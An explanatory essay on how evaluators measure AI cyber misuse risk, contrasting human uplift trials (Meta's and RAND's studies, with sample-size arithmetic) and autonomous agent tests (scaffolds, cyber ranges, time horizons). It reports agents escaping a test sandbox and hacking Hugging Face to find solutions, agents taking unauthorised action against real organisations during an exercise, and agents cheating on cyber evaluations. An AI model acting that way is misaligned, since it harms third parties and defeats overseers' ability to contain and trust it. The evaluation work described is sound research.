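# Human uplift and autonomous use in assessing AI cyber misuse risk

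## What is the difference between an AI that helps an attacker and an AI that attacks by itself?

Cyber misuse of AI is the use of an AI model to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems without permission. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test how much easier new models make such attacks, and they consider two kinds of use. In the first, a person carries out the attack with the model's help. Human uplift is how much more that person can achieve than a similar person using existing tools. In the second, called autonomous use, a person sets a goal and an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools as well as write text) plans and carries out the steps with little further direction.

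A thief could use AI to steal the same customer records from a mid-sized retailer in two ways. In the first, she asks a chatbot what kind of weakness to look for, types every command herself, pastes the error messages back into the chat and decides when to try another route. The model never accesses the retailer's network, and she has to notice if its advice is wrong. In the second, she gives an agent the retailer's name, tells it to fetch the customer records and leaves it to work alone. The agent surveys the network, picks a way in, runs the commands, reads the output and tries something else when a command fails.

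Security specialists would describe both versions with the same attack chain, the sequence of steps in an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the seven-stage chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a weakness to make it run (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), controls the compromised machine from outside (command and control) and does whatever the attack was for (actions on objectives). The thief with the chatbot gets advice but still has to carry out all seven stages, whereas the agent carries them out for the thief.

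### Who does which part of the work

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two. It helps to divide an attack into five jobs and ask who does each one.

| Job | Chat advice | Supervised agent | Goal-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Person | Person | Person |
| Planning | Person, with the model's suggestions | Agent, with a person approving or changing the plan | Agent |
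| Executing | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Checking results | Person | Agent, with a person reviewing at important points | Agent |
| Recovering from errors | Person, often after asking again | Agent for routine errors, person for the rest | Agent |

The same model can belong in any of the three columns. To move it from left to right, someone has to build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, makes the strong claim that a general-purpose model with the right scaffold and ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

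Autonomy is therefore partly a choice somebody makes about a system, and it can vary while the underlying model's skill stays fixed. Somebody can use a very capable model only for chat advice, or leave a mediocre one to run unattended, although it will mostly fail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrates this by taking one agent, with the same tools and the same request, through five levels of user involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, concludes that capability tests are not enough to measure autonomy, and that evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user.

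*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars to security work. Its levels run from 0 (no tools) to 5 (no human needed under any conditions). At Level 2, the model suggests a plan and a human executes it. At Level 3, the system can run a complete attack sequence in a well-defined setting but needs a human for validation and unusual cases. At Level 4, it handles the whole security assessment, still under human oversight. In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches regarded Level 5 as an aspiration that no system had reached.

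He counts anyone who can veto the result as a working part of the system, even if the veto could come long after the agent has finished. His main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester (a tool that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses) that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. The company behind XBOW advertised it as needing no human input, yet its own security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. This is a fair objection to the advertising, but it matters less for misuse, because the team reviewed the reports to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools, which would not apply to a criminal. A system that is only semi-autonomous when its maker runs it may need fewer people when run by someone who cares less about mistakes.

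The percentage of an attack that is automated can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a case in which an attacker used a developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with humans acting only at critical decision points. This case belongs in the middle column of the table because the attackers still made some decisions themselves, although the share of effort automated would suggest something close to the right-hand column.

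*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the far end of the range, beyond an agent that completes one errand overnight. It defines these agents, or HACCAs, as AI systems that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns on their own, about as well as today's leading criminal hacking groups or state-linked attackers. A HACCA would operate across the full life cycle of an attack without meaningful human direction. It would also have to sustain itself, for instance by setting up its own infrastructure and evading detection and shutdown.

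The definition of a HACCA requires both a degree of independence and a standard of performance, and a system can meet one requirement without the other. An agent that breaks into a neglected website unsupervised is fully autonomous, but its performance falls far short of the standard. A model that helps an expert team through a difficult operation may contribute work of a very high standard while the team makes every decision.

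### A comparison and a success rate

Evaluators have to ask different questions about human uplift and autonomous use. An uplift study evaluates whether a model improves a human's ability to execute a specific type of attack, compared with the same task without the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, reproduces this definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The study measures the gap between two groups of similar people, so the result depends on the people as much as on the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes uplift trials as measurements of joint human-AI performance.

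To assess autonomous use, an evaluator runs the agent on a task repeatedly and counts how often it succeeds. The test needs no human participants, although a human score on the same task helps in interpreting the result.

We cannot safely infer how much a model helps a human attacker from how often it succeeds alone, or the reverse. Suppose an agent working alone completes three out of ten intrusions on a test network. A professional who would complete nine unaided may gain almost nothing from the same model. A beginner who would complete none may gain a great deal, or may gain nothing because she cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Now suppose the agent always stalls at the fourth of ten steps. Its success rate is zero, but a person who can do that step herself might have the agent do the other nine.

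The same kinds of test can be used to study both an AI that helps an attacker and one that attacks by itself, which adds to the confusion. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". It usually isolates one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page or working out what a compiled program does. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a player can safely attempt a multi-step attack. People can attempt either kind of test, with or without a model's help, and so can an agent on its own, so you can't tell from the format alone whether a test measures a model's help to an attacker or its ability to attack by itself.

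*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats "uplift" and "autonomy" as distinct pathways to cyber misuse, but its test for uplift also measures what AI agents do by themselves. The report uses capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles to test uplift, because they correspond to the separate technical skills an attacker needs, and full-chain attacks in more realistic environments to test autonomy. In the CTF experiments, AI agents worked through the puzzles in an isolated environment with no human participants, so there was no comparison between people with the model and people without it. The puzzles served as a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for a step of a real attack. Inferring uplift from the scores requires assuming that a skill an agent shows alone will reach a person as useful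 help. That assumption is plausible for a self-contained problem such as decoding a message, but much less obvious for a long operation, in which the person has to understand the advice, apply it to an unfamiliar system and notice when it has gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues' results show how the same finding can have different implications for autonomous attacks and for AI that assists a person. The agents solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also rarely corrected themselves after an error, so they tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all. This severely limits autonomous use, since an unattended agent that cannot get past an error stops there. It may hardly matter to a person with some training if she can correct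 the errors herself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems failing in similar ways during long attacks. They executed irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state or could not recover from simple errors without a human. Both accounts are from February 2026 and are now dated. By July, OpenAI (2026) was citing cyber-range results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as evidence that newer models could increasingly sustain complex, multi-step operations over long periods.

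### Three kinds of added risk

Rodriguez and colleagues divide the cyber risk from advanced models into three categories. Capability uplift is an improvement in skill, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift is an increase in the number or speed of attacks, even if nobody becomes more skilled. Novel risks from autonomous systems arise when software conducts reconnaissance, deceives people or carries out attacks by itself.

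The same model can create all three kinds of risk. Someone who has never written malicious software may use it to get working code, which is capability uplift. An experienced fraud gang may use it to prepare a week's worth of messages in a day without learning anything new, which is throughput uplift. A third user may put the model in a scaffold and leave it to look for vulnerable systems unattended, which is autonomous use. These cases differ in the threat actor, meaning the person or group that might attack, described by skill, money, time, organisation and equipment, and in how that actor has set up the model.

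The categories do not exactly match the distinction between helping an attacker and attacking alone. Throughput uplift can come about either way, because a gang can work faster with a chatbot or run a hundred agents at once. Running agents can raise throughput further, because if a person has to read each result and type each command, that person's time limits the number of attacks. The person's attention is then the bottleneck, meaning the step in the attack chain that most limits how many attackers succeed or how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says full automation could let attackers operate at a much greater scale because it removes this bottleneck.

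An early result from Google DeepMind also shows that a model can add to the risk of misuse without being an impressive attacker itself. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since superseded, 50 challenges based on bottlenecks they had identified in real attacks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at that time mainly increased the speed and scale at which threat actors could work and did not give them breakthrough abilities. Had they asked only whether the model could conduct a difficult attack alone, the answer would have been close to no, and they would have missed the effect on speed and scale.

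### Attacks that nobody asked for

All the cases described so far are misuse because somebody wants the attack, however little that person does. An agent can also attack without anyone asking it to, as happened in the summer of 2026.

In July, during an internal test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. The testers had asked the models to attack the software in the test but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

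The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to that framing in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, a news report from the week of the disclosure. He said that people had decided to switch off specific safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use) and that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. In the same report, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, described the attack as almost entirely self-directed and pointed to the agent's apparently independent choice of victim. Cools has a good case about responsibility, because OpenAI chose the test, the reduced safeguards and the environment that failed to contain the models. But the evidence suggests that the testers did not request the attack, which supports Shea-Blymyer's view. OpenAI's later account quotes a line from one agent's reasoning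 that describes the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope".

Who chose the target is a useful clue to whether an AI helped an attacker or attacked by itself, but it isn't enough on its own. A criminal might tell an agent to steal from any company it can get into. The agent then picks the victim, but the theft is still misuse because the criminal wanted a theft. The distinction depends on whether a person wanted that kind of attack on somebody in the victim's position. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as when an owner tells an agent to make money by any means, neither asking for a crime nor ruling one out.

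*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly distinguishes misaligned models from dangerous ones. A model is misaligned if it does not behave as its developers and users intend. A model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned. The two problems call for different protections. A filter for malicious requests may stop the thief who wants the retailer's records, but it is little help when the request is legitimate and the agent departs from it halfway through.

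The July incident is still relevant to misuse, because agents could presumably do the same things for an attacker that they did unasked. According to OpenAI, the main role belonged to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of reasoning effort, and the agents pooled their work through an improvised message board. An attacker without comparable access and computing power could not count on the same result.

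## How is the help a model gives to a human attacker measured?

Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps a human attacker. The best of these are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the design used in drug trials. Researchers randomly choose who gets the model, so people with and without it should differ in little else, and a large gap between their results probably comes from the model.

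Few people have run such a trial with a language model. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run one or were running one. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, on subjects from biological risk to medicine and cybersecurity, with a median of 110 participants. All but one were randomised.

### The steps of a trial

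Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new chatbot helps beginners break into a small company's network. It can't recruit criminals, so it needs stand-ins, perhaps students or office workers who know a little about computers. If it also worries about more capable attackers, it recruits people with technical training as a separate tier, because the chatbot may help one tier much more than the other. It should set the rules for sorting people into tiers before the trial starts, so that the researchers can't move people between tiers afterwards until they find an interesting result.

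The institute then randomises within each tier, giving the chatbot to half of the beginners and half of the technical participants. Randomisation tends to balance qualities that nobody measured, such as patience or a useful hobby. But when the groups are small, one can still end up with most of the talented people by luck.

The people without the chatbot form the control group, and the institute has to decide what tools they may use. Real attackers have search engines, manuals and free hacking software, so a control group without them would do unrealistically badly, making the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Some of the trials that Paskov and colleagues heard about gave the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. A measured uplift of 10 points therefore means little until we know what the control group had. *STREAM (ChemBio)*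 (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that even a control group with only internet access may now get help from AI, because search engines include AI-written answers.

Participants need a time limit and something safe to attack, usually a cyber range or a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. Researchers also have to limit the possible attack routes, or they couldn't score the results. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift along one route doesn't rule it out along the others. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, said of the simulated network, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

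Before anyone starts, the researchers also write down what counts as success. They might require the participant to run a command with full control of the target machine, and also record whether the participant reached a few earlier checkpoints. Ideally the scorers don't know who had the chatbot. The participants do know, unlike patients who can't tell a drug from a placebo, and those who expect the chatbot to help may try harder. This extra effort is a distortion for some purposes, but for others it is part of the effect, since a real attacker also knows that he has a chatbot.

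### Calculating uplift

The last step is to compare the two groups. For one type of actor and one task,

**uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model**

If 38 of 100 beginners succeed with the chatbot and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Uplift can also be negative, which would mean that the chatbot hindered people.

Another 200 beginners would give a somewhat different answer, so researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate. They calculate a 95% interval by a method which, over many repetitions of the trial, would capture the true uplift about 95% of the time. Writing *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the success rates with and without the model, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ for the sizes of the two groups, the usual approximation is

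uplift ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ]

With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 30 points. It excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention. With the same success rates and 39 people in each group, the interval runs from about −2 to 38 points. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant, although the best estimate is still 18 points.

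*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, which gives 1.9 in the example. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks scored in different units, and it makes changes in a rare ability easier to see. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but their ratios are 5 and 1.08. The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because it can be multiplied by the number of people who try. A difference of 18 points means 18 more successes for every 100 attempts.

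The ratio is infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. I would be cautious about drawing that conclusion from a small trial.

If 5% of beginners could succeed without the model, a control group of 39 would still contain no successes about 14% of the time.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, states that AI organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. OpenAI, for instance, has used it to mean one model's improvement over an earlier one, which doesn't involve human performance.

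### Meta's before-and-after study

In July 2024, Meta published an early study of uplift in hacking in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), and its design shows what randomisation protects against. The study tested Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, on 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half were technical staff from other fields, whom the study counted as novices. Each person spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine with the help of a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour on a different machine, with both a search engine and an unmoderated version of the model in a chat window.

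The study divided each attack into four phases: finding which services the machine was running, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer then checked their claims against a record of the commands they typed.

The 31 novices completed 32 phases in an hour without the model and 39 in an hour with it. Wan and colleagues correctly describe this as 22% more, but the novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, so they rose from about 26% to 31% of the maximum. None of them gained full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither change was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. The novices' p-value means that if the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

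Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the model in the second hour. The participants had just practised on a similar problem, so some of the novices' improvement could have been a learning effect. The order could also have made results in the second hour worse. Wan and colleagues mention that some sessions ran late, which may have put people under more time pressure in that hour. The researchers randomised which machine came first, which should have cancelled out any difference in difficulty between the two machines, but this could not separate the effect of having the model from the effect of being in the second hour.

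A better version of this design would give half of the participants the model in the first hour and the other half the model in the second, so that practice would benefit both conditions. But people who started with the model might use what they learned from it in their unassisted hour, which would make the model look less helpful than it was. Separate randomised groups avoid this problem but need more people, because differences in skill no longer largely cancel out as they do when each person is compared with themselves.

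Meta's study also gives a good reason not to rely on users' own impressions. Of the 31 novices, 22 said the model had helped them learn faster, but across the study, favourable opinions of the model correlated only very weakly with actual improvements in speed.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute later commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The researchers were particularly interested in attackers less skilled than expert hackers, so they compared novices with a more technical group.

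The participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those in the AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant for either group, so Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for uplift as limited.

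They suggest that the larger estimate for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a similar pattern in a hacking contest, where the advantage of AI-assisted teams over human-only teams shrank as skill rose. The trial alone can't settle whether AI helps novices more. The 18-point effect is uncertain, and the 13-point gap between the two tiers is even more uncertain because it combines the errors of both estimates.

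Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures weren't significant either. They also compare only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If the chatbot helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would make the AI group slower on average, and the comparison would understate the increase in speed.

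Uplift for novices was strongest early in the attack, on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. The chatbot seems to have given novices some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, and did less to improve their execution of every later step. If they are right, the main effect of a chatbot may be to increase the number of people who get started. Another possible explanation is that fewer novices would have reached the later questions, so a trial of this size had less chance of detecting uplift there.

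Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people get from commercial chatbots that sometimes refuse, whereas Meta had removed the refusals. An attacker who knew how to get around refusals, or who used a model without them, might have gained more than RAND's participants.

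### How many people a trial needs

Whether a result that is not statistically significant can fairly be read as showing that the models didn't help depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of producing a significant result if the uplift is real.

RAND's summary gives the 18-point difference without the completion rates behind it, so assume for illustration that 20% of novices succeed without AI and 38% succeed with it. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The number of people needed in each group is then

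*n* = [ 1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates, here 0.29. The two terms in the brackets come to 1.258 and 0.529. Their sum squared is 3.19, and dividing by 0.18² gives 98.6, so the trial needs 99 novices in each group, or 198 in total. RAND had 157 people across both tiers.

If RAND's participants had been split evenly by tier as well as by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. With the assumed success rates, a trial with groups of that size would detect a true 18-point uplift only about 42% of the time.

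Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the cost:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 0.05 | 80% | 99 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.05 | 95% | 163 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.005 | 80% | 168 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 80% | 1,094 |

The last row shows that a few dozen people are far too few to detect a 5-point uplift, like the one RAND estimated for technical participants. Many trials in neighbouring fields have been smaller than RAND's. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one with 30 experts and another with eight participants.

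The second and third rows reflect a disagreement about which mistake is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level at 0.005, so that claims of a new effect require stronger evidence. For a decision about whether to release a model, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, since a false alarm can be checked with another trial. A trial that satisfies both standards would need about 249 people per group.

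To show that uplift is small, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, because failing to find uplift is not enough. The researcher chooses in advance the largest tolerable uplift, say 10 percentage points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. This is a demanding standard. Even if 20% succeeded in each of two groups of 39, the relevant confidence interval would run from about −15 to 15 points, so the trial could not exclude a 10-point uplift.

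Not everyone thinks that more participants are the answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on an attempt to develop a trial protocol with volunteers, and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. That seems right for a small pilot, and RAND's observation about onboarding is a valuable example of such description. But a developer can't learn from a description of how people used a chatbot whether it doubled a beginner's chance of success, and may need to know that when deciding whether to release a model.

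### Why a well-run trial can still mislead

When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a trial can't show whether the model helped. This floor effect occurred on RAND's harder chains. It also occurred in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, in which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole workflow. With equal groups, that would be four people against five. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps provides more data, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* records a modest benefit on those steps. The drawback is that an attacker who completes three steps out of four may still achieve nothing.

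Participants also lack an attacker's motives. A volunteer who gets stuck can go home, while a criminal who expects to be paid may keep trying for weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that proper incentives can dramatically affect performance. But a generous prize also gives the control group a reason to cheat, which is easy to do with a chatbot at home. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without the model and 38% with it, and a third of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 26%, and the measured uplift falls from 18 points to 12. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they deal with this by blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty after the trial so that participants can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data.

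Uplift also depends on how skilled a person is at using AI. One practitioner from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner who had never used such a tool would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI made novices much more accurate, but on many of the tests they still did worse than the models did alone, possibly because they relied on the models too little. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every trial to include a third condition in which the model does the task by itself. If the model alone does better than the people using it, training people to use it better could increase uplift without any improvement in the model.

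The model can also change during a trial. A practitioner on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing far more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If this happens during a three-month trial, early and late participants have effectively used different models. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version throughout the study.

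### The case for uplift trials, and their cost

Despite these difficulties, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. They object that the usual tests leave out the user. Benchmarks score the model alone. Human raters judge whether an answer looks harmful but don't try to use it. Red teams, who deliberately try to provoke harmful output, usually stop once they have it, and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. A model could therefore produce alarming text that adds nothing to what attackers can already find, or help them a great deal without producing anything obviously alarming.

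The argument is sound, but the evidence is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Only one, Meta's, concerns hacking, and four were published without a sample size.

One reason for this is the time and work that uplift trials require. If all of RAND's participants used their full eight hours, the trial took more than 1,200 hours of their time, not counting the work of building the challenges and checking the results. A developer can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but rerunning an uplift trial means recruiting a new group of people, as one practitioner pointed out to Paskov and colleagues.

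Delay may be the more serious objection. RAND tested chatbots from August 2025 or earlier and published its results on 28 May 2026. Less than a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved the same challenges with little human guidance. The trial is still good evidence of what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but it is not a sound estimate of what they can do now.

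Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save time by forecasting uplift. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying. There are far too few hacking trials to establish this relationship. The relationship might also stop holding when people switch from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an agent do the work, because the same benchmark score would then correspond to a very different kind of help.

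A more practical way to cut the cost of a trial is to test only part of the attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Testing one such task would take less of each participant's time than testing a whole attack chain, so the same budget would pay for more participants. The trial's value would also depend on whether the researchers had picked the right bottleneck and whether attackers could manage the steps before and after it.

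## How is a model that attacks with little oversight measured?

A test of autonomous use is easier to repeat than an uplift trial because it needs no volunteers. But the agent's success rate depends heavily on its tools, its budget and the kind of network it attacks.

### The steps of an agent test

Suppose the institute that ran the trial with beginners now wants to know whether the same model could break into the small company's network by itself. It first sets a goal that a program can easily check, such as obtaining a particular file. A goal like "do as much damage as possible" would be hard to score. The institute also decides where the agent starts. An agent that starts inside the network doesn't have to find a way in, which may be the hardest part of a real attack. The instructions shouldn't give away anything a real attacker would have to discover, such as which machine has the weakness.

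The agent then needs a scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and starts again. When the record of a run grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model. Most of the paper's experiments concerned software, mathematics and medicine, but it also drew on hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run under almost the same rules.

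Some teams put far more work than others into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes agents that teams built for hacking contests. One team spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another spent 17 hours, and most of its prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing the flag and make it study the puzzle before choosing an approach.

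The institute must also decide whether the agent may use the internet. A real attacker would use it, so cutting it off makes a test less realistic, though safer. AISI deliberately allowed access, for realism, in an exercise that tested seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. During the exercise, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model can read and write in a run. In the tests that McFadyen and colleagues drew on, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt at a puzzle and 100 million per attempt at a cyber range. These totals include text the model reads, so an agent that rereads a long record at every step uses up its allowance quickly.

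The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI gave agents five attempts at each of 71 puzzles. Each attempt should start from a fresh copy of the system, because building on progress from an earlier attempt would inflate the score. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

A test of full autonomy allows no human help during a run. If someone helps a stuck agent, the result describes a supervised agent, and evaluators should report it separately. Automatic feedback can also help an agent. AISI's software told the agents whether they had completed the task, though not whether they were getting closer. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback in other subjects. On difficult exam questions, the chance to resubmit answers raised the model's score by 25 percentage points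 when it learned whether each answer was right, and by only 9 when it didn't. On command-line tasks, the feedback made no significant difference. Such feedback seems fair in a hacking test, since an attacker usually knows whether they have obtained the data they wanted, such as customer records.

Finally, a program scores the run by checking for the flag or counting the steps completed. This is quick and consistent, but the score doesn't show whether the agent succeeded in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore needs to read the records of runs scored as successful before counting those runs as successful attacks.

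### What puzzles, scenarios and ranges capture

Capture-the-flag puzzles are short and separate, so evaluators can run dozens of them and see which skills an agent lacks. However, an agent could solve every puzzle and still fail at an attack that requires the same skills in the right order. Sperisen and colleagues also think the puzzles may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly all of them and the scores no longer show which model is better.

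Long scenarios test whether an agent can combine its skills. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate problems, particularly in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but could not carry out a full operation. The scenarios required it to choose between routes on partial evidence, keep track of what it had done and recover from failed actions. It could not reliably put its techniques in order and adapt them as the situation changed.

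A cyber range tests an agent across a whole network. Experts build AISI's ranges from simulated machines, services and weaknesses, arranged in a chain that starts once the attacker has some access. The agent has to work out which machines matter and use what it learns on one to reach the next. Ranges take a long time to build, so evaluators have few of them, and a model's result may depend on the peculiarities of one imaginary company.

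In most of these tests, the builder has planted a weakness and knows that a solution exists. Irregular has also tested agents on real software, where no one knows in advance whether there is a solution. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This is stronger evidence that a model can discover new flaws than success on planted ones, though finding a flaw in a program is only part of an attack on an organisation.

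### How to calculate a time horizon

A score of 70% means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. A time horizon measures difficulty by how long a task would take a human expert. If an agent has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The hour refers to the expert's time, and the agent may take five minutes or a whole day.

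Evaluators first time experts on each task or ask them for an estimate. They then run the agent on all the tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A common choice is

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)]

where *t* is the expert's time in minutes, *a* reflects the agent's ability and *b* is how steeply its success falls with each doubling of the task's length. The horizon for a chosen success rate *p* is the value of *t* for which

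log₂ *t* = [*a* − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))] ÷ *b*

If *a* is 6 and *b* is 0.8, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon is about 54 minutes. Because the same agent's horizon can differ this much, readers can't interpret a horizon quoted without its success rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

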